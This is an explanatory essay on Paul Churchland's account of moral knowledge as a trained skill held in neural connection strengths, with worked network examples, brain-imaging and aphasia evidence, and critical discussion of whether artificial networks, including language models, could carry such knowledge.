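# Churchland on moral knowledge and whether neural networks, living or artificial, can carry it

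## Neural networks and the question of moral knowledge

Moral knowledge, in a broad sense, means getting moral matters right, and not by accident. The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland argued that in people it is mainly a trained skill, stored in the strengths of the connections between nerve cells. On this view, knowing a list of rules does not make someone morally knowledgeable. Artificial neural networks, which are computer simulations of many simple connected units, also learn by changing the strengths of their connections. This raises the question of whether such a network could have moral knowledge too, or whether moral knowledge requires something more, such as rules, reasons or feeling.

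Churchland's account of people is not enough to establish that artificial networks can carry moral knowledge. One could accept that brains store moral skill in their connections and still think that an artificial network, trained differently and with nothing at stake, stores something else.

### Churchland's path to neural networks

Churchland's interest in networks grew out of an earlier doubt about how people ordinarily talk about minds. His wife, the philosopher Patricia Churchland, recalls in the autobiographical chapter *Patricia Smith Churchland* (2024) that he suggested in their early years that explanations of behaviour by beliefs and intentions might one day need radical revision, much as "element" stopped meaning earth, air, fire and water. Wilfrid Sellars, his doctoral supervisor at Pittsburgh, encouraged him. Both Churchlands then took posts at the University of Manitoba, where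 she dissected a human brain in a medical school course. He also joined her in a laboratory that studied how circuits in a cat's spinal cord produce walking.

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argued that everyday psychology, with its beliefs that something is so and its desires that something be so, is a theory, and possibly a radically false one. This theory treats learning as storing and handling sentence-like states. But infants and animals learn without language, and handling such states is itself a learned skill.

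The article lacked a worked-out replacement. Artificial networks supplied one from about 1986, and three books followed. According to *Brainwork*, McCauley's (1993) review of the first book, *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), its central claim is that what a creature knows is the whole array of connection strengths between its neurons, and that knowledge one can put into sentences is a small and rather unusual part of it. *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995) presented the idea to general readers and extended it to the social world. In a passage from that book, reposted as *Paul M. Churchland on Looking in the Mirror*, Churchland observes that the picture of people as creatures with beliefs and desires also underlies moral and legal discussion, so revising the picture would affect those too.

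The third book, *Plato's Camera* (2012), distinguishes several levels of learning, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises. The most basic is the slow adjustment of connections. The next is the reuse of an existing concept in a new domain, as when Newton saw that the force that pulls an apple down might also hold the moon in its orbit. The highest level, which Churchland thinks only humans reach, works through language, culture and institutions. Language therefore has a place in his theory, but it comes late and builds on older kinds of learning.

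Patricia Churchland worked more on neurobiology and Paul Churchland more on network models, though the two influenced each other constantly, according to Matthew Brown, a philosopher whose dissertation Paul supervised (*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, Blog of the APA, 2026). In *How do neurons know?* (2004), Patricia writes that what she knows depends on the configuration of connections among her neurons, on the chemical interactions between them, and on how the different types of neuron respond. Paul's formula includes only the connections. Her later work goes further into the chemistry and traces moral norms to social attachment, which in mammals depends on the brain chemicals oxytocin and vasopressin. A computer can simulate connections of adjustable strength fairly directly, but if the chemistry matters in its own right, conclusions about brains are harder to extend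 to artificial networks.

### How a network learns

In *Neuroscience*, a chapter of the textbook *Matter and Consciousness*, Churchland explains step by step how a small network tells underwater mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. It is a simplified version of one that Gorman and Sejnowski explored. The network has three layers, with 13 input units, seven middle units and two output units. Each input unit represents the echo's energy at one sound frequency as an activity level between 0 and 1. Every input unit connects to every middle unit, and every middle unit connects to both output units, which makes 91 + 14 = 105 connections.

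Every connection has a strength, or weight, which is positive if the sending unit excites the receiving unit and negative if it inhibits it. A unit in the middle layer multiplies each incoming activity level by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and puts the total through an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The output units do the same with the results from the seven middle units. An output of (1, 0) stands for a mine and (0, 1) for a rock. The middle layer is called the hidden layer only because it neither receives input from outside the network nor produces the network's output.

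The weights are small random numbers at first, so the first mine echo produces a useless output, say (0.49, 0.51). The trainer knows that the echo came from a mine, so the output should have been (1, 0). Subtracting the actual output from the correct one gives an error of 0.51 on one output unit and −0.51 on the other. In Churchland's telling, the computer then raises the first weight by a tiny amount and runs the echo again. If the output has moved closer to (1, 0), it keeps the change. If not, it tries lowering the weight, and if that fails too, it leaves the weight alone. It does this for all 105 weights, then for the other 99 recorded echoes, and then repeats the whole round many times.

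Churchland calls this the back-propagation of errors. Strictly, the name belongs to a quicker method with the same aim. Instead of testing weights one at a time, it uses calculus to work out, for all of them together, how much the total error *E* would change if a given weight *w* changed slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new *w* = old *w* − (step size) × ∂*E*/∂*w*

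Either way, the network gradually makes fewer mistakes. By the end of training, it sorts the recorded echoes into mines and rocks fairly reliably, although nobody has given it a rule for telling them apart. It does nearly as well on new echoes, provided the training examples were representative.

The effect of training is easiest to see in the hidden layer. At any moment, the activity levels of its seven units form an activation pattern. One can treat this pattern as a point in a seven-dimensional space, the layer's activation space, where nearby points stand for similar things. Before training, mine and rock echoes are scattered across this space. Afterwards, mine echoes fall in one region and rock echoes in another. The centre of each region works as a prototype, a typical case to which the network assimilates new ones. An echo that lands near the border produces an ambiguous output such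 as (0.4, 0.7).

As a model of the brain, training by error correction has a serious defect, which Churchland admits. It needs someone who knows the right answers in advance, and animals in the wild have no such tutor. The brain also seems to have no way of sending detailed information about errors back to each connection responsible. He therefore prefers Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist D. O. Hebb, in which a connection grows stronger when a strong signal along it repeatedly coincides with high activity in the receiving neuron. A neuron that learns this way becomes sensitive to patterns that recur in experience, without a teacher. This fits the biology better, and sensitivity to what happens often may be good enough for telling mines from rocks. It is less clear that it is good enough for telling right from wrong, since a common pattern of conduct can be a bad one.

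In the mine network, signals run only from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that run backwards, so its response depends on its own preceding state as well as on the current input. It can therefore pick up patterns that unfold in time, such as a walking gait or the arc of a bouncing ball, and can respond differently to the same input in different contexts. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1995) opens *Thoughts as Activation Vectors in Recurrent Nets*, a review of *The Engine of Reason*, with Polonius, who at Hamlet's prompting sees one cloud as a camel, then a weasel, then a whale. The cloud need not change. On Churchland's account, feedback within the network moves the activation pattern from one prototype to another.

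### The face network and its descendants

Churchland's favourite illustration is a network trained on photographs to tell faces from other things, male faces from female ones, and a handful of named people from one another. Training first divides the activation space of the network's hidden layer into a region for faces and a region for everything else, then divides the face region into male and female halves. Each half contains small areas for particular individuals, where different photographs of the same person land close together. Faces of ambiguous gender fall near the boundary between the two halves. He proposed that moral categories such as lying or cheating occupy a space of the same kind.

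The example rests on real experiments, including those of the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell. In *EMPATH*, Cottrell and Metcalfe (1990) first trained a network to reproduce images of faces after compressing them through a narrow hidden layer, which forced it to find regularities. The features it found were enough to get 99 percent of identity judgements right on the training images. Emotions proved harder, and the networks tended to confuse dissimilar ones. This weakness matters for moral perception, much of which depends on noticing what other people feel.

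Brains also probably don't start from scratch with faces, as the network does. Reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews fault Churchland for passing over evidence that human and monkey newborns can tell faces from scrambled features, and that monkeys who had never seen a face, because their keepers wore masks, later distinguished individual faces almost normally. The reviewers grant that brains may well represent faces in the kind of space he describes, but the evidence undermines his claim that learning alone builds it. An artificial network might therefore lack a head start that every infant has.

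Whether moral knowledge lies in a network's weights or in the divisions of its activation space affects what it would take for a machine to share that knowledge. People who learn from different examples end up with different weights, but they may divide their activation spaces in much the same way. McCauley quotes Churchland as saying that people react alike because of these similar divisions, not because their connections match. An artificial network could therefore share a person's concepts without copying anyone's brain, as long as it divided its space in the same way. But Churchland also held that the weights determine how a system will change with further experience, so two systems that sort today's cases identically could sort cases differently after more learning.

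Today's language models, the large networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, differ from these early networks in several ways. The face network took in images, while language models take in text, though many now also handle images and sound. They have many billions of weights. Most use a design called the transformer, which processes each piece of text by computing how much each of the other available pieces should affect it. They first learn to predict how a text continues. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the examples. Further training then shapes how they answer and act.

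Language models share layered units, adjustable weights, activation patterns, and training that reduces error with the face network. Brown concludes that the technical advances since 2012 are mostly philosophically insignificant. Transformers, for instance, perform some of the functions that Churchland assigned to recurrent connections, and a model does take its own earlier words as input as it writes. The change from images to text is harder to dismiss. Brown acknowledges that any knowledge of the world a language model gets from text is second-hand, acquired through a medium that Churchland often criticised as a poor way to represent things. A model trained on text alone has only what people wrote about cruelty and can't learn about it by seeing someone cry, as a child partly does.

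### Knowing how, knowing that, and understanding

Philosophers distinguish know-how, which people show by doing something well, from knowledge that some statement is true. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the standard example of the first, and knowing that Paris is in France is an example of the second. Patricia Churchland notes, however, that some of her knowledge is a bit of both and some is not exactly either. She can put into words how to change a tyre, but not how she constructs a logical argument.

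Trained networks seem best suited to know-how. The mine network, for example, sorts echoes well but contains no statement about them. Facts are a harder case for Churchland, as the reviewers of *Plato's Camera* point out. Suppose a colleague shows you the house where she lives. You learn this at once, without any slow adjustment, and what you learn links a particular person to a particular place, so it is not a region of a single activation space. The reviewers argue that the parts of such a memory combine much as words do in a sentence, which is close to the picture Churchland rejected. The example counts against his treating such structure as marginal, but it does not show that a network cannot hold facts, because the reviewers themselves build the memory out of links between regions of several activation spaces.

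Both kinds of knowledge are familiar in morals. A person can know that it is wrong to humiliate people and still not notice when a joke at dinner starts to humiliate someone. Another person notices at once and changes the subject, but would struggle to state the principle behind doing so.

Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong, as well as judging correctly that it is. A girl whose parents have told her not to read her brother's diary may know that reading it is wrong just by trusting them. She understands better once she sees that the diary is private and that he relies on others to leave it alone. She may then see, without being told, that the same goes for his phone. It is disputed whether this understanding is itself a kind of skill, and whether a person can have it without being able to put the reason into words.

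## Churchland's account: moral knowledge as a trained skill

Churchland gave his fullest account of moral knowledge in *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998). He restated it for a wider audience in *Rules* (2015), where he also argued against theories that base morality on rules. Churchland thinks a morally knowledgeable adult has skills in the same sense that a trained network does. She can tell what is going on between people, herself included, and deal with them successfully.

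Churchland offers an explanation of what happens in people when they recognise right and wrong, argue about them and get better at both. He did not expect neuroscience to settle what is right. A complete theory of how scientists' brains work would not explain how stars evolve, and he holds that, similarly, a theory of moral thinking would not be a theory of justice. Moral and political thinkers would still have to develop one.

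### The moral activation space

Churchland suggests that moral training divides an activation space in the brain step by step, as training did in the face network. It first separates morally significant actions from insignificant ones, such as buttoning a coat. Within the significant region, bad actions fall on one side and praiseworthy ones on the other. The bad region contains smaller regions for lying, cheating, betraying, stealing, tormenting and murdering, each with a prototype at its centre. Similar vices lie close together, as do similar virtues, while very different kinds of action lie far apart.

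Because the region for cheating lies inside the region for bad actions, anyone who sees an act as cheating already sees it as bad, without having to condemn it in a separate step. This fits words that carry a judgement, such as "cheating" and "tormenting", better than it fits "lying", because people can agree that a remark was a lie and still ask whether telling it was wrong.

The skill involves responding to situations as well as recognising them. Another activation space, for the neurons that drive the muscles, holds learned patterns of behaviour. Connections between the two spaces allow recognition of a situation to produce a response to it.

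Churchland's moral space was a conjecture, and he labelled his diagram of it as one. The diagram shows only three of the many dimensions such a space would have. Researchers who trained face networks could read the activity of every hidden unit and see where each photograph fell in the space, but nobody had done that for the neurons of a person watching a theft. Churchland argued by analogy that since training builds a map of this kind for faces, and people seem to learn morals from examples much as they learn faces, the brain probably has a moral map too.

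Brain imaging has since given the analogy some support. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, scanned 64 people while they rated short descriptions of bad behaviour. Some of the acts broke moral norms, such as those of care, fairness, loyalty or authority, while others broke only conventions, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. According to UC Santa Barbara's report on the study, *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, judging every kind of moral violation engaged a general network of brain regions that overlaps with the regions people use to work out what others are thinking. Finer patterns within those regions differed enough for a machine-learning program to identify which kind of violation a person was judging. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*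 (2026) similarly summarises the wider imaging literature as showing overlapping but separable patterns.

These results fit two parts of the conjecture, the boundary between moral and non-moral matters and the separate patterns for different kinds of wrong. They do not establish the rest, because a program can tell patterns apart by any consistent difference between them. Churchland's map also requires that the distances between patterns match how alike people find the acts, and that the verdict on an act depend on which prototype its pattern lies nearest. The researchers took their categories from an existing psychological theory, and these are much broader than lying or cheating. Each point in a brain scan pools the activity of a great many neurons, so the scans give a coarse view of any activation space.

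Hopp and colleagues found no single "moral hotspot" for each kind of violation, since the patterns spread across many brain regions. This does not refute Churchland's account, because his "hot spots" are regions of an activation space, and a pattern in such a space can involve neurons scattered widely through the brain. The spread fits less well with his suggestion that the moral map belongs to one particular layer of neurons.

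### Seeing an act as theft

According to Churchland, moral perception happens when the pattern of activity in some layer at least half a dozen connections beyond the senses comes close enough to a moral prototype the person has already learned. The current scene and the trained connections together produce this pattern. He expects moral perception, like perception in general, to be affected by what the person has just been thinking about, her interests and the surrounding context, and to lead her to jump to conclusions when the evidence is incomplete.

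In his main example, Churchland asks the reader to imagine being eight years old and eating lunch at school. You notice Johnny quietly trying to take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael, and you see this at once as theft. Your eyes detect only a boy, a hand, a bag and a piece of fruit. When you see theft, you also understand that the banana belongs to Michael, that he will be upset when he finds out, that Johnny lacks self-control, and that a noisy quarrel will follow unless someone steps in.

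The added information comes from the prototype, which holds what you have learned from earlier cases about how thefts usually go. Churchland therefore distinguishes representing a scene from understanding it. You understand a scene when you assimilate it to a prototype and so apply that stored information to it. Understanding in this sense requires less than grasping why theft is wrong, though the prototype already supplies some of what an explanation would need, such as Michael's ownership and his likely distress.

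The prototype also suggests what to do. You might tell Johnny off in front of everyone, take the banana and give it back, or fetch the teacher. Your choice depends on how big and mean Johnny is, whether the class's disapproval will bother him, and how fair the teacher tends to be. Boelsen, in *Applied Metascience of Neuroethics*, a commentary on the 2015 paper, distinguishes two levels. The stored knowledge belongs to the network, below the level at which one can speak of a person knowing or deciding anything, while the child applies it to Johnny and the banana.

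Speed matters to the argument because a child in a classroom has no time to search a long list of instructions. By Churchland's figures, successive layers of neurons respond about ten milliseconds apart, so a signal can pass through several layers and the brain can recognize someone's emotion within a few tenths of a second. A considered moral judgment may take longer. The people Hopp's team scanned rated moral violations more slowly than breaches of convention. Churchland's claim is about the first reading of a scene, which later thought can revise.

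The first reading can also be wrong. Suppose that Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny earlier, and that everyone except you saw it but was too frightened of Michael to object. Johnny was taking back his own lunch, and your scolding has wronged him a second time. Churchland's explanation is that your brain matched the scene to a prototype that fitted only some of its features. If what happens next differs enough from what the prototype led you to expect, the activation pattern leaves the region for theft and settles in another, and the scene suddenly makes sense in a new way. He calls this a "click". On this account, a person can make a moral error by putting a case in the wrong category, without misapplying a rule, and later events can reveal the mistake.

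The example also exposes a gap in Churchland's theory. Theft and retrieval can look exactly the same. The difference is whose banana it is, which is a fact about a particular banana and a particular boy. Critics of *Plato's Camera* thought the theory handled such facts badly, and here a moral verdict depends on one. Churchland can reply that recurrent connections bring background information into how a network interprets a scene, but he does not explain in either paper how a network stores the information that this banana is Johnny's.

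### How many prototypes a brain could hold

Even an eight-year-old is ready for far more than banana thefts. Churchland mentions a classmate who presses her hand onto a sharp pencil, the class rabbit escaping from its cage, and a small fire in the book corner. To show that a brain has room for so many categories, he makes a rough estimate from a network he calls a cartoon. Its 4,096 input units, which stand for the retina, each connect to all 80 units in a middle layer, for a total of 4,096 × 80 = 327,680 connections. The middle layer feeds five output units, each for a different emotion.

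If 327,680 connections are enough for five categories, each category takes 65,536 of them. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At the same rate, they would provide for

(5 / 327,680) × 100 trillion ≈ 1.5 billion prototypes.

Churchland does not believe that people have that many, and he presents the figure as a theoretical upper limit.

The scaling is weak because categories share connections rather than each using up a fixed portion of them. A sixth emotion in the cartoon network would need only one more output unit and 80 more connections to it, if the middle layer already responded distinctively to faces showing that emotion. The face network in *EMPATH*, which Cottrell and Metcalfe actually trained, shows the same thing. Its 4,096 inputs fed only 40 hidden units, through 163,840 connections. The features it extracted were then used to name 20 people, tell their sex and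 sort eight emotions, which makes about 30 categories at some 5,500 connections each. Scaled up to a brain, that ratio would give around 18 billion prototypes, twelve times Churchland's supposed upper limit, although the network was not good at sorting emotions.

Other considerations lower the number. Many of the brain's connections control breathing, posture and movement, and recognising one kind of situation may take several layers of connections in a row. The estimate makes it plausible that a brain has room for a great many categories, but it doesn't provide a usable figure for the total, or any figure for how many are moral.

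### Ambiguity and conflict

Churchland holds that a situation is morally ambiguous when it comes close to more than one prototype and the prototypes call for incompatible actions. He thinks some ambiguity is always with us, because social life is endlessly varied and each person brings different interests and information to it. His example is whether to tell a friend about a trivial but hurtful remark that someone has made about them. You want to keep quiet when you think of your friend's feelings, but you want to tell when you think of what friends owe one another. Your view can flip back and forth as your attention shifts, although the facts stay the same.

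The same thing can happen between two people. Even with identical moral training and the same categories, they may disagree because they know or notice different things, or have different hopes and fears. The child who scolds Johnny disagrees in this way with the classmates who saw the earlier theft, and one sentence about the theft could settle it.

In deeper disagreements, two people may have learned moral concepts so different that their activation spaces have different structures. Churchland observes that even communication then becomes hard, since neither side can appeal to a prototype that the other has. Someone who grew up in a community where children held all food in common might know exactly who brought which banana and still see no theft. More information about the case would not help, because that person would have to learn a new category, which takes time and many examples.

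The distinction is useful in principle but hard to apply. Two people who still disagree after a long conversation may have different concepts, or they may share the same concepts but weigh some detail differently. What they say will often fit either explanation. Comparing their activation spaces directly would settle the question, but nobody can yet do this for human brains in the detail that Churchland's account requires.

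### Argument as moving someone between prototypes

Churchland thinks that in a real moral argument, each side usually draws attention to certain features of the case and presses its similarity to a prototype that both sides share. Each side aims to shift the other's activation pattern from the region where it has settled to a different one. Philosophers often present moral argument as deduction from general premises that both sides accept, but Churchland thinks real arguments rarely have that form.

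A small illustration with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that a hidden layer has only two units, so that every activation pattern is a point on a flat map. The prototype for lying is at (0.9, 0.2) and the prototype for tact is at (0.2, 0.8). Someone has told a friend that his dull speech went well, and a listener's first reaction to this white lie is the pattern (0.6, 0.5). Its distance from the lying prototype is

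√((0.6 − 0.9)² + (0.5 − 0.2)²) = √0.18 ≈ 0.42.

The pattern's distance from tact, calculated the same way, is 0.50. It is closer to lying, so the listener disapproves. Then someone reminds her how nervous the friend had been and how much a kind word meant to him. The reminder shifts the pattern to (0.5, 0.6).

| The white lie | Activation pattern | Distance from lying | Distance from tact | Seen as |
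|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.50 | lying |
| After stress on the friend's feelings | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.57 | 0.36 | tact |

The verdict flips, although the prototypes have not moved and no weight has changed. The listener has the same concepts but sees this case differently. The small change was enough because the case began near the border. A lie told to cheat a widow of her savings might start at (0.85, 0.25). The same shift would take it to (0.75, 0.35), which is still 0.21 from lying and 0.71 from tact. This matches the common experience that a few words can change someone's mind about a borderline case but make no difference to a flagrant one. A real network would have many more units, and few of them would have a meaning we could name.

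Churchland uses abortion as an example. The two sides often begin by citing rules, one about an innocent person's right to live and the other about a woman's right to control her own body. Churchland says this rarely settles anything, because the real disagreement is over whether an early fetus counts as a person. One side therefore likens it to a mindless cluster of cells, no more a person than a newly planted acorn is an oak. The other side likens it to a defenceless human being and asks why killing a newborn should be wrong if killing a fetus is not. Each side is trying to get the fetus classified under a prototype whose moral standing nobody disputes.

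This describes much of the public debate well, but not all of it. Some defenders of abortion grant for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person, so they are not trying to change its category, but they maintain that a woman still has no duty to sustain it with her body. Churchland could answer that they are comparing pregnancy with something else, such as a demand that one person keep another alive at great personal sacrifice, so the dispute is still about likeness to familiar cases. The answer is reasonable, but it widens the theory so much that almost any argument will count as an appeal to some prototype.

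A more serious difficulty is that the account describes persuasion, and flattery, tiredness or a well-chosen photograph can move an activation pattern just as a good argument can. Churchland needs a way to distinguish the changes that improve a person's view from those that distort it. He does speak of categorising a case "rationally and accurately", and the lunchroom example suggests that he means avoiding categories that lead to expectations events then contradict. This test stops helping sooner in the case of the fetus, because two people may agree on every biological fact about it and expect the same things to happen, yet still put it in different categories.

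Prototypes can also stretch to cover new cases. The philosopher David DeMoss gives an everyday example in *Aristotle, Connectionism, and the Morally Excellent Brain*. A student in a lunch queue is about to take a ham sandwich, but she has been reading about animal rights. The thought of suffering pigs is now uncomfortably similar to her prototype of suffering persons, which normally disposes her to help, so she hesitates. Her existing prototype has extended to pigs without anyone giving her a new principle.

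Churchland explains whole moral theories in a similar way. Hobbes presented our various duties as parts of a social contract, Kant as instances of a single categorical imperative, and Rawls as rules that people would choose if they did not know their place in society. In network terms, situations that used to activate many separate prototypes come to activate one more general prototype, often borrowed from another area of life. The older prototypes then look like special cases of it. Churchland compares this with the discovery that the planets move as projectiles do. General theories therefore have a place in his account, but they come after skill with particular cases.

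People make most of these arguments in words, and Churchland later gave that fact more weight. In *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2007), a reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, he agrees that moral thinking depends on the language and institutions around the brain as well as on the brain. He writes that an account of brain mechanisms alone would be "missing something vital".

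### Virtues and character

If moral knowledge is a skill, it is natural to treat the virtues as skills too. For Churchland, they are skills of perceiving, reflecting on, imagining, reasoning about and navigating social life. A child has to learn the lasting structure of her society, including its offices, practices and prohibitions, and to recognise quickly where she and others stand within it at a given moment. She also learns how dealings between people normally go, how to help repair them when they go wrong, and how to avoid disasters. This takes years, and adults can keep improving.

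A person's moral character is their individual profile of these skills. One person may be quick to notice distress but bad at admitting fault, while another is scrupulously fair but slow to see that a joke has hurt someone. Brains differ from the start and people have different histories, so no two profiles are alike. Churchland thinks this is probably a good thing, because one ideal profile is hard to specify and he believes humanity learns more by tolerating a range of well-informed experiments in living than by enforcing one pattern. He adds that this does not support the view that there is nothing to learn.

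The account also leads Churchland to reject the idea of sudden moral conversion. He traces that idea to two mistaken views of character. One identifies good character with accepting the right rules, and the other with having the right desires, such as a desire for the general happiness. A person might adopt a rule or commit herself to a goal in a single day, but finely tuned habits of perception and conduct take decades to acquire, so the convert has at best made a start.

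Skill at reading and managing people is not always a virtue, however. A swindler needs to know whom to approach, what the victim hopes for, and when the victim is becoming suspicious, and he may be better at all of this than most honest people. Churchland can say that the swindler's skills are the wrong ones, or that they form a bad profile, but the notion of a skill is not enough to establish that. He comes close to conceding the point when he describes moral failure as the lack of a "suitable" set of prototypes. He grants that words like "suitable" and "normal" get part of their meaning from the moral understanding found in common sense and the law, and not only from neurobiology. His account explains what kind of thing a character is, but it relies on moral judgement from elsewhere to determine which characters are good.

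### The link with Aristotle

Churchland recognises that his account, though reached in a new way, is a version of virtue ethics, an old approach to morality that starts from good character rather than from rules or the results of actions. He calls Aristotle its original champion and counts himself, Mark Johnson, Owen Flanagan and Alasdair MacIntyre among its modern adherents. He has more confidence in moral progress than Flanagan or MacIntyre.

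Churchland's account closely resembles Aristotle's in Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle holds that people are naturally able to acquire virtues but are not born with them. They acquire them by practice, becoming just by doing just things, as builders learn by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. Aristotle also criticises people who hope to become good by discussing virtue, comparing them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but do nothing he prescribes. Churchland makes much the same objection to the sudden convert.

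DeMoss works out the parallel in detail, using "connectionism" for the theory that the mind is a network of this kind. Adults tell children to let another child have a turn or to return a ball to its owner, often without giving reasons, and these commands serve as the training examples. Through practice on many such cases, the child forms both a general concept of fairness and the habit of acting fairly. Aristotle's practical wisdom includes an ability to see what a particular situation calls for. DeMoss identifies this with a trained network's ability to turn a pattern of input into a fitting action, much as a crab's nervous system turns the sight of food into a well-aimed movement of its claws.

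DeMoss's argument depends on his claim that recognising a goal and being disposed to pursue it are a single event in the network. If so, a brain that has learned to see unfairness has thereby learned to act against it. But an artificial network can recognise something without being disposed to act on it. A network trained to sort faces displays a name on a screen, and DeMoss acknowledges that this form of output is arbitrary and presumably built in. Recognition leads to suitable action only where training has also shaped the connections between the two. People, too, can see that a colleague is being treated unfairly and do nothing.

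Aristotle himself thought the comparison with skill had a limit. In a chapter titled, in one translation, *The conditions of virtuous action as distinct from artistic production*, he says that writing something grammatical by chance or at someone else's prompting does not make a person a grammarian. That takes knowledge, and virtue requires more than knowledge. A house can be sound whatever the builder's reasons were, but a person acts justly only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and does so from a firm and lasting character. Churchland's trained skills could account for the knowledge and the lasting character, but less easily for choosing a just act for its own sake, because someone can be expert at recognising theft and not mind it.

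## Whether moral knowledge needs rules and language

Churchland developed his account in opposition to an older and more popular one. In *Rules*, he quotes a textbook that defines morality as "a set of fundamental rules that guide our actions", and he estimates that this definition fits at least ninety percent of Western moral philosophy. On that view, a person with moral knowledge is someone who has the right rules, and a trained network could have it only if it somehow contained them.

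Churchland offers four arguments against the view that moral knowledge needs rules and language. Social animals behave well without language, a relative of his stayed trustworthy and fair after losing her language, experts in other fields cannot state what they know, and neurons are too slow to search through a long list of rules. By a rule he means a sentence that someone could state and consult. This definition matters because some of his opponents believe in rules that nobody has ever put into words.

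### Animals without language

Chimpanzees, wolves, baboons and lions live in groups with a stable order that the young have to learn. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that snatches food from an infant, and may give the food back. Wolves comfort an injured companion and defend it afterwards. Churchland regards all this as moral perception and moral conduct. Since none of these animals can express a rule, he concludes that rules cannot be guiding them.

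The philosopher Michael Stingl defends a similar view of chimpanzees in a chapter of Campbell and Hunter's collection *Moral Epistemology Naturalized* (2000). A chimpanzee that breaks up a fight sometimes sides with the weaker party against its own ally, which Stingl takes as a hint of concern for every member of the group. He thinks chimpanzees have a limited capacity to register what matters morally and people have a better one.

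A sceptic can accept that the animals behave this way but offer a simpler explanation. A juvenile that stops stealing may only have learned what gets it hit, and a lion that waits its turn at a carcass may be giving way to a stronger lion. The chimpanzee that helps the underdog is harder to explain this way, since it risks losing an ally. Still, the argument shows at most that some decent conduct needs no sentences. It leaves open whether that conduct amounts to moral knowledge, and whether an animal might follow a rule it has no words for.

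### Aunt Betty and the studies of aphasia

The second argument uses a human case, Churchland's Aunt Betty, whose stroke left her with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension. She could still drive, shop, cook dinner and enjoy a football game on television. She also still trusted people, and they could still trust her. She followed what was going on among the children, comforted them when they cried, and shared out small pastries fairly at lunch. Churchland says that she could no longer form or understand any rule and evidently did not need to.

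This is a family's recollection of one woman from about thirty years earlier, and it includes no test results. Churchland may also overstate what global aphasia destroys. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) describes two people with the condition. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and both had severe trouble with grammar, but they did well at matching words to pictures and picking out synonyms. Betty may have kept more language than her family realised.

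Better evidence now exists on what people can think after losing most of their language. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two people whose brain damage had left them at or below chance in understanding sentences. They scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a standard test of finding the missing piece in a pattern of shapes. They also had to work out how one list of numbers turns into another, for example what 8, 4, 2 becomes if 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7 and 6, 8 becomes 8, 6, 8. Their performance on both tasks was intact. Brain scans of healthy adults showed that the regions that process language took no part in such reasoning. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, the same laboratory had earlier found that social reasoning does not rely on language either. *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia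 and Alzheimer's Disease* (2016), by other researchers, reports that people with Broca's aphasia, which mainly affects speech production, could still work out what characters in pictures were thinking.

These findings make Betty's case more believable, but they weaken Churchland's argument from it. He infers from her loss of language that she had also lost her rules. But people who could barely understand a sentence managed the number task, which requires discovering a rule and applying it to a new case. Someone who can grasp "put the last number in front as well" without words might also grasp "everyone gets the same" without words, and share out pastries by that rule.

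Larger studies suggest that aphasia does impair reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not. One task was to arrange pictures into a story. The patients with aphasia earned 35 percent of the available points and the others earned 61 percent, though the two groups were about equally good at matching faces. In a second comparison, 81 patients sorted cards by a hidden principle that changed without warning. Those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six rounds, and the rest completed 4.4. Patients with poorer comprehension tended to do worse at sorting.

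Group averages like these cannot show that reasoning depends on language. Strokes that cause aphasia tend to be large, and in the first comparison the patients with aphasia had, on average, more than four times as much damaged area as the others. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for size statistically, but that does not account for which neighbouring regions each stroke damaged. But even one person who reasons normally with almost no language is evidence that reasoning can continue without it, at least in an adult who once had it. The picture task is still relevant, because following a story is closer to moral perception than continuing a list of numbers is.

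Like Betty, all these patients had learned right from wrong with the help of language, often decades earlier. Someone who had never had any language would be a fairer test of whether moral knowledge needs it. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no exposure to language, spoken or signed, until she was 32. Her family, who communicated with her by pointing and miming, said she did household chores and looked after her younger siblings. On a reasoning test that uses patterns, she solved every item that needed only a visual match but just 20 percent of those that required working out a relation. She also consistently failed to put the story pictures in order.

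Chelsea's family life counts in favour of Churchland, since looking after small children takes patience and some sense of what they need. Her test results suggest that she may have been unable to follow some moral matters, such as a promise whose terms had changed. Nobody reports testing her on such matters, so her case cannot settle how far moral knowledge can develop without language.

There is also evidence that language is not enough. After surgeons disconnect a patient's two brain hemispheres, researchers can question the left hemisphere, which handles language in most people, more or less on its own. Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues (2017) report in *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres* that, in earlier studies of this kind, such patients judged actions in spoken or written stories by their outcomes and neglected the person's intentions. Most adults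 give intentions great weight. Someone can apparently understand every sentence of a story and still miss much of what makes the act in it wrong.

### Experts who cannot say what they know

Churchland's third argument compares moral people with concert pianists, basketball stars and chess masters. A point guard, who directs a basketball team's attack, can tell a beginner to bring the ball up the court and pass it to whoever has the best chance of scoring. The beginner still doesn't know how to recognise that chance or how to get the pass past a defender. Ten thousand more instructions would not help, because he could never recall the right one in time. Churchland also mentions a congressman who defended the public display of the Ten Commandments on television but could name only three of them. The congressman was presumably decent enough, but his decency did not come from consulting the list.

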